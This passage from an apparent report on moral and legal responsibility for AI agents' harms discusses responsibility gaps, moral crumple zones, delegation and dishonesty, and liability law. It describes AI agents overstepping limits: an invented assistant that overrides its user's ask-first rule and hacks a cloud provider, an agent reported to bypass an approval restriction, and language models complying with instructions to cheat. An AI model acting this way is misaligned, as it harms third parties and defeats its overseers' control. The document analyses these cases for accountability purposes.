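4. Human supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine is too fast, knows more than the supervisor or would cost too much to watch.
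5. Society can't do without such machines.
6. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since installation.

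Premise 1 is plausible, but a person can exercise control well before the harm. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink and drive. A person can also know the relevant facts without foreseeing the particular accident. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors, but people can deserve blame for taking a risk. If a trial shows that the agent invents a delivery date in one message out of 200, and it sends 60 messages a day, the firm should expect about six invented dates in 20 working days. The managers can't predict which messages will be wrong, but if they let the agent write to clients without any check, they are to blame for exposing clients to that risk.

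Premise 2 doesn't quite fit most office agents. The language model in such an agent usually stays the same between the provider's updates, although the agent may keep notes about its user. But Matthias also points out that testing is the only way to find out what a neural network has learned, and this applies whether or not the network is still learning. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. An agent can therefore be unpredictable even if it doesn't learn while in use.

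Premise 3 is true of the particular act but not of the conditions in which the agent works. The firm can't foresee a sentence in an email, but it can block every message that promises a date until an engineer has approved it. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog makes a similar distinction for autonomous weapons. Officials who knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes are responsible for those crimes. A responsibility gap is most plausible when they didn't know the weapon could commit them, but even then they may be to blame for not finding out.

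Premise 4 includes machines that are too expensive to supervise, but expense is a weak excuse because someone chose to save the money. Premise 5 is convincing for Matthias's examples, such as planetary exploration and traffic control, but less so for the engineering firm, which could have its staff write to clients.

A narrower version of the conclusion still holds. Nobody deserves blame if the provider tests the agent thoroughly, the firm sets sensible limits, the employee takes reasonable care and the agent still causes a harm that nobody had reason to expect. Matthias accepts that this also happens with ordinary machines. When a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, we blame nobody and society bears the cost.

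### Many hands

It was hard to assign blame for what computers do well before today's learning systems. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. Many people contribute to an outcome (the problem of "many hands"), people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it.

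Nissenbaum illustrated the problem of many hands with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in six known accidents in the 1980s. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the machine could deliver radiation while its display showed that it had delivered none, so technicians gave further doses. So many programmers and executives had worked on the product that it was hard to tell which of them were responsible.

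Coeckelbergh (2010) argues in *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic* that control in engineering is often partial and spread among many people, who are uncertain about the consequences of their work. Yet the usual response to engineering disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill is to hold individuals or organisations fully responsible.

If the problem is many hands, people may be to blame but hard to identify. Suppose the provider made the approval prompt easy to switch off, the head of IT switched it off, and a manager doubled the number of emails the agent handled. Each can argue that the agent's mistake would have caused no harm if the others had done their jobs. That doesn't excuse anyone who could have foreseen that nobody else was checking. Finding fault with the manager also doesn't make the head of IT less guilty, because there is no fixed amount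 of blame to divide between them.

Many hands can explain only some cases. Even with a complete record of who did what, it may turn out that everyone acted reasonably.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply extends Matthias's own account of ordinary machines, in which operators signal that they accept responsibility for a machine by switching it on. A firm that knowingly switches on an unpredictable agent could likewise accept responsibility for its unexpected behavior. Nyholm and Lang make a similar proposal for opaque AI in healthcare. They agree that such systems create responsibility gaps, and argue that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for outcomes they are not strictly to blame for.

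This would help the client, because someone would have to explain what happened, apologise and put it right, even if nobody had done wrong. In the terms used earlier for the firm's staff, it makes someone accountable without showing that anyone is to blame.

Accepting responsibility for an agent's actions counts for little unless the acceptance is informed and free. A provider that hides how often its agent invents dates can't fairly leave the firm using it responsible for those errors. A firm might also require employees to accept responsibility for everything their agents do. An employee who would lose her job if she refused, and who has no say in the agent's settings, has accepted very little responsibility in the moral sense.

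### Several gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has treated several different problems as one. Matthias was concerned with culpability, but AI can also make it harder for people to explain their decisions or to recognise their duties. The gaps have different causes, so closing one may leave the others open.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | A remedy that fits |
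|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | An agent errs in a way nobody could have foreseen | Clear standards of care for testing and use |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions to one another | The employee can't tell the client why the agent chose the date | Readable records and time to study them |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain decisions to the public | A city can't explain why its contractor's system refused a benefit | Contracts that open the system to scrutiny |
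| Active responsibility | People who see, and can act on, their duty to prevent harm | A manager counts only the hours an agent saves | Training, and authority to stop the agent |

They criticise three responses to these gaps. "Fatalism", which they attribute to Matthias, is the view that the culpability gap is new and unsolvable. "Deflationism" is the view that it is neither new nor a problem, and "solutionism" that a technical or legal fix will be enough. But a law that makes the firm pay for every false date, for example, compensates the client without helping the employee explain what happened.

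### Can a gap be acceptable?

The most developed deflationist view that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss comes from Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. On their view, society can treat AI the same way if it reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person affected, and fails as rarely as technically feasible.

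Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that calling a gap acceptable in AI assumes an agreed standard of care. Engineers have established such standards for bridges, but people still disagree about what a careful designer or user of AI would do, so they can't easily tell an unavoidable accident from a careless one. The objection should weaken as standards develop, and it is already weaker for simple precautions such as a spending limit.

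Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He focuses on tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. For example, someone with one rescue crew and two flooded villages will wrong somebody whatever she does. People cope by deluding themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by choosing and living with the psychological consequences. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare them some of this psychological burden without passing it to another person, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

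The argument applies only to tragic choices, and few of the tasks that people now give to agents involve one. An agent that gives a false delivery date, for example, is not making a tragic choice. The choice must also be truly tragic, and a manager who wants to dismiss staff without feeling responsible has a motive to describe an ordinary choice as tragic and let an agent make it.

### Meaningful human control

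Designers can also try to prevent gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it stands for the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately be in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned this principle into a philosophical account with two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. If the firm has a good reason not to promise dates without an engineer's approval, the agent should wait for that approval before promising one. An agent that promises dates with or without approval fails to track the reason.

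*Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* sets out a tracing condition, which requires a system to be designed so that people can trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must properly understand the system, both technically and morally. Naming a manager on a form doesn't meet the condition if he doesn't know that the agent invents dates or doesn't realise that he is responsible for its mistakes.

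An agent can meet either the tracking or the tracing condition without meeting the other. If it reliably waits for the engineer but nobody at the firm understands its limits, it meets the tracking condition but not the tracing one. The reverse is true when a well-informed manager has taken charge of an agent that doesn't follow his rules.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A firm could satisfy both with good rules and an informed manager, and having an employee approve every email might not satisfy either. But it is hard to decide whose reasons the agent should track. The firm may want a quick answer that keeps the client happy, the client wants a true one, and the provider may want an agent that rarely interrupts. If the firm is dishonest, an agent that tracked its wishes would be under the firm's control but would still wrong the client. The word "moral" in the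 tracking condition is meant to exclude this case, but people must then agree on which reasons are moral.

### The moral crumple zone

In a responsibility gap, no one can properly be blamed. Elish describes the opposite danger, that people blame the wrong person. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

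One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pointed it down, and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action set off the alarm. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

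The French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training and responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish argues that the reports made the pilots' errors stand for the failure of the whole system, though she doesn't claim that the pilots did nothing wrong. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced in this way. In her counterexample, the Therac-25, news coverage blamed the computer.

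#### The employee who clicked "approve"

An approval prompt can create a moral crumple zone on a small scale. Elish gives the example of Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers "sign off" on automated lane changes by clicking the turn signal. Such a click records that a person agreed, whether or not she was in a position to judge.

Suppose the firm's agent asks the employee to approve its reply to the client, and she approves it. If the full message was on her screen, she had time to read it, and she knew that the engineers were busy until June, then she had both control and knowledge, so she deserves some blame for the false date. If the prompt read only "Send reply about delivery?", she could have refused but had no reason to. If the prompt falsely stated that an engineer had approved the date, the agent misled her about the fact she needed to know.

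The case is hardest if the date was visible but the message was her 50th that day. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that many careful people would have missed the date too. That doesn't excuse her completely, because people can be at fault for a common mistake. But it does count against the manager who decided that one person should approve sixty messages a day, since he had hours to think about the risk while she had only seconds. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a similar military problem. Operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked the training to do so.

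Her excuse would be stronger if she had warned the manager that she couldn't keep up, and weaker if she had told him that she read every message. Investigators should therefore ask what she saw, how long she had and who set the pace before treating the click as an admission of fault.

### Delegation and dishonesty

The cases so far involve mistakes that nobody wanted, but people can also use an agent to do something they would hesitate to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a die-roll game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Everyone saw the same rolls, which earned 35 cents if reported honestly and up to 60 cents if not.

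In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Results were similar in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate. In a third, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language.

| Way of reporting | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
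| Writing a rule for each number | Rules that reported every number correctly | About 75% |
| Choosing one of three sets of training examples | The accurate set | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | The setting "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |
| Writing instructions in ordinary language | Instructions the writers themselves classed as honest | About 75% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly to avoid seeing themselves as cheats. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone cheat without spelling out the lie, as they would have to in a rule like "if the die shows 1, report 6". The explanation fits the results, but participants' reports of their moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

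The 15% figure needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when the researchers instead compared the size of the reported rolls. The stakes were also tiny, and a person who would cheat for 25 cents in a game might not cheat with a client's money.

Language models also followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. When the written instructions asked for full cheating, human stand-ins complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases across the die game and a similar game about tax, although they earned more by complying. Language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave.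 The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions.

A human assistant can check a dishonest employer by refusing to lie, and shares the blame if they agree to. An agent that simply complies removes that check and leaves more of the blame with the person who gave the order. Keeping the order vague doesn't remove that person's blame. In the die game, the machine could increase the profit only by misreporting, so anyone who understood the game and chose "maximize profit" knew enough to deserve blame for the result. At work, a goal such as "get the client to sign" can usually be met honestly, so the manager who sets it may not have wanted any lies. He is still at fault if he knows the agent tends to lie under such goals and sets no limits on it.

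Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that let people easily claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A provider that offers such an interface after seeing these results takes on some responsibility for how people use it. The findings also count against a broad reading of Danaher's argument, because the relief that machines offer people facing a tragic choice may also make it easier to commit ordinary wrongs.

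Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. The effect may therefore depend on the task and on what the interface lets people choose.

### What can experiments show about blame?

Experiments on delegation show what people do and sometimes why. Researchers can also ask observers to divide the blame when an employee and her agent both overlook a wrong date. To test Elish's idea, they could vary how much control the employee had while keeping her the last person to handle the message. If observers blamed her as much when she had almost no control, their judgement would depend on her position, not on her power to prevent the harm.

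A result like that would help the employee and the firm predict how a client or a newspaper will react. It wouldn't show that the employee deserved the blame, because observers can be unfair. American headlines about the investigators' report on Flight 447, for example, gave a one-sided account of the crash. If observers gave an agent half the blame, that wouldn't show it was morally responsible either, because they might only mean that it caused half the problem.

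Some philosophers give people's reactions a larger role. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace part of the dispute over responsibility gaps to an older disagreement about the place of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, in a theory of responsibility. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, then whom people resent is evidence about who is responsible. But people can have the facts wrong and resent someone who isn't a fitting target.

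Whether the employee could have noticed the false date is partly an empirical question, and experiments with planted errors can help answer it. If almost none of her colleagues catch such errors under the same workload, it is hard to argue that she should have known, and the manager can no longer claim that he thought her approval was a real check.

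## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm?

A court can order someone to pay for an agent's mistake without deciding who deserves the blame, but the injured party must show that the facts support a recognised legal claim. The main ones are breach of contract, negligence, liability for a defective product and unlawful access to a computer, and each requires the claimant to prove different things.

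Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community how liability claims would work when AI agents cause harm. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises their discussions, which covered private law, mainly Singapore's, and works through an invented case. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, companies that would benefit from some answers more than others, although the members did not speak for their employers.

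### A class booking that becomes a break-in

Alice uses an AI personal assistant that can operate a web browser. Its provider, Company Y, built it on another company's language model, and it clicks and types using a third company's software. Y's terms say that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice has given the agent a link to a document that contains her phone number and credit card details and is stored with a cloud company, Z. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it buys anything or takes any other high-impact action that she hasn't explicitly authorised.

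She tells it to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the document, although Z has taken industry-standard security measures. The break-in causes further downtime, which costs Z money, and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers then lose money to identity theft.

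The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the break-in as a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice first. But she was asleep, and it expected the class to fill up.

Alice is a user. The group considered treating her as a deployer because she set the agent's goals and limits, but decided against it. Z and its other customers are third parties who want compensation.

### Why the agent can't be the defendant

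Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person and has no money. Air Canada came close to suggesting otherwise in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes that the chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this advice.

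Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason Moffatt should have known which part of the site to believe. He received $650.88 in damages, which Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* describes as essentially the difference between the two fares.

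The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada has little authority as precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and can't bind the courts. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats it as a small step from earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed tools.

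*Moffatt* would help the client in Lyon more than it would help Z. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found a duty of care, an inaccurate statement, carelessness in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss. If the engineering firm's agent gives the client a false delivery date and he plans around it, he can try to prove each of these. Z can't, because the agent never told it anything it could have relied on. Z can use *Moffatt* only to argue that the people behind the software can't shift responsibility onto it.

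The remaining question is whose act the break-in was. IMDA explains that when an agent follows instructions, existing law can treat the agent's act as that of the person who gave them. This is much harder when the agent departs from its instructions, as Alice's did. If a human assistant had done the same, the employer might have been liable for a wrong committed in the course of the job. The group briefly considered whether such rules could apply to AI agents but concentrated on contract and negligence.

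### Contract

A claimant suing for breach of contract usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must show that the defendant made a binding promise and broke it. US rules on promises made by software long predate today's agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Its official comments treat such a program as a tool, and hold that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also lets electronic agents form contracts, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

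Under these rules, an employee who lets her agent book a hotel room will have trouble avoiding the bill on the grounds that she never saw the booking. The model law lets a person undo some mistakes she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. This could help a receptionist who typed the wrong date into the agent's form and had no chance to correct it, but the rule was not written for a user whose own agent chose the wrong date.

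The word "attributable" also leaves room for argument about an agent that ignored its instructions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the closest Singapore case, a cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update its security credentials, and a trading program then sold at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to reverse the trades, arguing that the other side knew of the mistake. Because programs had made the trades, the majority considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of the mistake, so the trades stood. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious error.

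Both approaches are hard to apply to AI agents. IMDA points out that an agent may make choices its programmer never considered, so the programmer's knowledge is little help in understanding those choices, and a company could escape responsibility by saying its agent behaved unexpectedly. The minority's approach avoids this problem but makes it harder to know in advance whether a deal will be upheld.

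Z's main obstacle is privity, the rule that a contract usually binds only the people who made it. Z has no contract with Y or the language model's developer, but it probably has one with Alice, since it stores her document. If Z's terms make customers responsible for any unauthorised access by their software, Z could claim that Alice breached the terms, whether or not she was careless. Alice could reply that the terms cover only her own conduct, and that she had told the agent to ask first. Even if Z won, Alice, as a private customer, might be unable to pay for Z's lost business.

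The identity theft victims have contracts only with Z. They could sue Z if it had promised better security than it delivered, but Z had met the industry standard.

If Alice had to pay Z, she would want the money back from Y, whose terms say that she is responsible. The group worried that every company in the chain could use such terms to pass the risk along until it reached the user, and some members asked whether disclaimers should have a limit. Singapore already limits them through its Unfair Contract Terms Act and its consumer protection law. A large business can also negotiate protections, which Alice had no chance to do. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agent's purchases once a week and which secures the right to cancel any purchase within that week.

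### Negligence

Z and the identity theft victims don't need a contract to sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the expected standard, and that this caused a loss that was not too remote. Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases involving agents, perhaps with some adaptation. Alice's case shows how much could go wrong for a claimant.

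#### Duty and breach

In Singapore, a duty of care requires foreseeable harm and a claimant and defendant who are sufficiently close in law, and policy reasons may still count against it. Y, which sold the agent, could object that owing a duty to Z, with which it never dealt, would mean owing one to the whole world. Z could answer that Y intended people to use its agent at scale and is expected to keep the product secure after selling it. Some members added that the more control a company has over how an agent works, the more reason it has to consider potential victims.

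If there is a duty, the claimant must then show what each party should have done differently. IMDA starts from what each party controlled.

| Party | What it controlled | What a claimant could argue | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and limits on harmful output | It released a model that would hack to finish an errand, or gave Y no warning | It couldn't foresee every use of a general model |
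| Maker of the browser tool | How the tool carries out clicks and typing | It should have blocked access to harmful sites | The tool did exactly what the agent selected |
| Company Y | The agent's design, tools, testing and oversight features | It relied on Alice's written instruction to prevent a break-in | It tested the agent and disclosed the remaining risk |
| Alice | Instructions, access to her data and monitoring | She let the agent work while she slept | She had told it to ask first |
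| Z | Its own security | It should have guarded against agents | It met the industry standard |

If a court found that Z had been careless too, it could reduce the damages Z recovers, but the argument against Z wouldn't make it liable for its own loss. The group was unsure whether a company in Z's position should take precautions specifically against AI agents. That may depend on how common agents become and whether the company wants them on its site.

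Alice seems to have a good defence. The group proposed judging someone like her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and she did more than many such users would. A claimant could argue that she should have watched the agent, but people gain little by delegating to a general-purpose agent if they have to watch it constantly.

The case against Y is more promising. A written instruction to ask first works only if the agent follows it, but Y could block the agent from using certain tools without the user's approval. This is straightforward for payments but harder for a break-in carried out through ordinary browser actions, because the software has to work out what a series of clicks will do. Y could therefore argue that no reasonable safeguard would have been certain to work, and a claimant would have to show what a careful provider does. The group did not find a clear threshold.

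#### Cause and remoteness

The agent's written reasoning would be useful evidence on causation. It suggests that the agent considered Alice's instruction and overrode it, so a better-worded instruction would probably not have prevented the harm. But IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning does not always accurately reflect how it reached a decision. The model's training, Y's design and Alice's request could also have caused the break-in together, and a claimant may need access to trade secrets to show what each contributed.

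The expense of proving a case could stop someone with a small loss from suing. Suppose one of the identity theft victims lost $3,000, and an expert would charge $20,000 to examine how Y had built the agent. Even with a strong case, the victim would lose money by suing individually unless the court made Y pay the costs. Moffatt could pursue a claim for $650.88 because he needed only a record of what the chatbot had told him and could take the case to a tribunal for small disputes. Some members thought courts could manage such problems of proof as they always have, while others thought AI made these problems far worse.

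A defendant can also argue that the loss was too remote. In negligence, the type of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but the precise way it came about does not. IMDA's example is a company that deploys a trading agent. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will lose people money, so the loss may not be too remote.

The result then depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. "Financial loss to someone else" is foreseeable for an assistant that holds a credit card, but "loss from a data breach at a cloud company" is much less foreseeable for one that books restaurants and classes. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts the risk. That argument would make nearly every harm foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would then rarely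 limit liability.

However, it is becoming harder to call break-ins unforeseeable. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the restriction and released the fix. IMDA published its paper in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. A provider that now says it did not know an agent might break into a server to finish a task will have to explain why it ignored such incidents.

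Every party in Alice's case may still have taken reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the loss with Z and the identity theft victims. This resembles the responsibility gap that Matthias described, but a legislature can close the legal gap by making someone pay even if they were not at fault.

### Product liability

For some harms, product liability lets a claimant win compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses arising from AI, so Z and the others would have to rely on another country's law.

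In the United States, a basic question is whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Y could also point out that American product liability law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, the only kind Alice suffered.

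The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective component, such as a language model, as well as for the finished product. Its terms can't exclude liability to an injured person, so a clause like Y's would not protect it against a claim under the directive.

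The directive also makes proof easier for claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented a plausible case. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant can have the court presume it by showing that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions. In most cases, it can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

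This seems to help people harmed by an agent that nobody fully understands, but the directive covers only certain kinds of loss. People, but not companies, can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves.

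If Alice's case took place in the EU with an agent first sold in 2027, the directive would do little for Z, which is a company and lost business, or for its customers, who lost money after their data leaked but did not have the data destroyed or corrupted by the agent. If the agent had permanently deleted a customer's family photographs, he could have claimed the cost of restoring them. Many of the harms that office agents are likely to cause, such as wrong bookings, false promises and misdirected payments, also fall outside the directive because people lose only money.

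The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, including some of these cases. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that certain faults had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims for purely financial loss now depend on each member state's own law of contract and fault. In the United States, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, but it will not change liability unless Congress passes it.

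### Computer-access law

If Alice's case took place in the United States, Z might also be able to sue over the break-in under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue for their losses. Z could easily meet the usual threshold of $5,000 in losses within a year, but it would still have to establish who accessed its servers and whether that person did so intentionally.

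In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, US courts considered who gains access through an agent. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant broke its terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, on the ground that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

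The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the assistant runs on the user's computer, takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon argued that these instructions made the assistant's actions Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a user's address, and said its servers never entered Amazon's.

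The court decided that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The opinion calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", while the Act applies to "whoever" gains access (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They limited the decision to the facts before them and the computer-access laws at issue, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant in other contexts, such as negligence.

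By the same reasoning, Alice, not Y, would have accessed Z's servers if Y's agent works like Comet. But the users in the Amazon case had told the assistant to go to Amazon. Alice had only asked for a place in a class, and her agent broke into Z while she slept, so it is hard to see how she accessed Z's servers intentionally. If Y's own servers had connected directly to Z's, Z could try to argue that the Amazon decision does not apply, but it would still need evidence that somebody at Y intended the break-in. A law that punishes human hackers may therefore apply to nobody when an agent decides to hack.

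In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman considers what happens to users when the provider is not liable. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who sends an agent to a site that forbids them may be in breach of contract. A person who uses an agent on dozens of sites is unlikely to read the terms of each one. Goldman also thinks that future courts will examine how much the provider helps the user, and may treat the provider as the relevant actor if that help exceeds some undefined threshold. He recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets.

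The dispute continues. A software industry association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision made it deeply uncertain when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

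Amazon also amended its complaint, and now alleges that Perplexity told the appeal court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December the district judge narrowed the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision depended on the evidence then before the court about how the assistant worked, so new evidence could lead to a different answer about who accesses Amazon.

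### When the seller acts for its customer

Courts can also hold a software company responsible because it acts on behalf of its customer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers that used it. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf. According to the complaint, Workday's tools did part of the employers' job by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. The judge saw no reason to treat this work differently because software did it.

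At this stage of a case, a judge only asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would support the claim, so the ruling doesn't show that Workday discriminated. The ruling is also compatible with the Perplexity decision. Both courts treated the software as something people use, but the judge in *Mobley* considered a function that employers had handed over to Workday, while the Ninth Circuit considered who had entered a computer.

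*Mobley* would not help Z, because discrimination law protects job applicants and Alice had not given Y any role in hiring. The case matters more for the engineering firm, because if the firm let an AI agent reject applicants, a rejected candidate might be able to sue the agent's provider as well as the firm. IMDA's working group noted that the provider's liability may depend on whether its service acts as the customer's legal agent or only carries out the customer's instructions.

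### Where should the loss fall?

If no claim succeeds, the victims bear the loss, although they had the least control over the agent and gained nothing from it. Anyone who argues against making a provider, deployer or user pay therefore has to explain why it would be better for people like Z's customers to bear the loss.

Providers can do the most to make an agent safer, and they can spread the cost of rare accidents over many customers. But some members of IMDA's group opposed strict liability, meaning liability without fault. They feared that a provider facing unlimited claims might stay out of some markets, and they objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike.

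A calculation shows why that last objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose that each year one user in 10,000 has an agent that does $100,000 of harm to others. The average harm is $10 per user. A safeguard that costs $2 per user would reduce the rate to one user in 50,000, and the average harm to $2. If providers have to pay for all harm, a careless provider pays $10 per user and a careful one pays $4, including the safeguard. If victims have to prove carelessness and succeed only one time in ten, the careless provider pays $1 per user, which is less than the safeguard would cost. Strict liability rewards care in this example because careful providers have fewer accidents, and no court has to identify the right safeguard. The calculation leaves out any useful products that such liability might keep off the market.

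A deployer decides what the agent may do and profits from the work the agent saves, but it can't retrain the model or guard against a fault the provider hasn't disclosed. Liability could fairly start with the deployer when the harm comes from a task or permission it chose, as long as it can recover its losses from the provider when the agent was defective.

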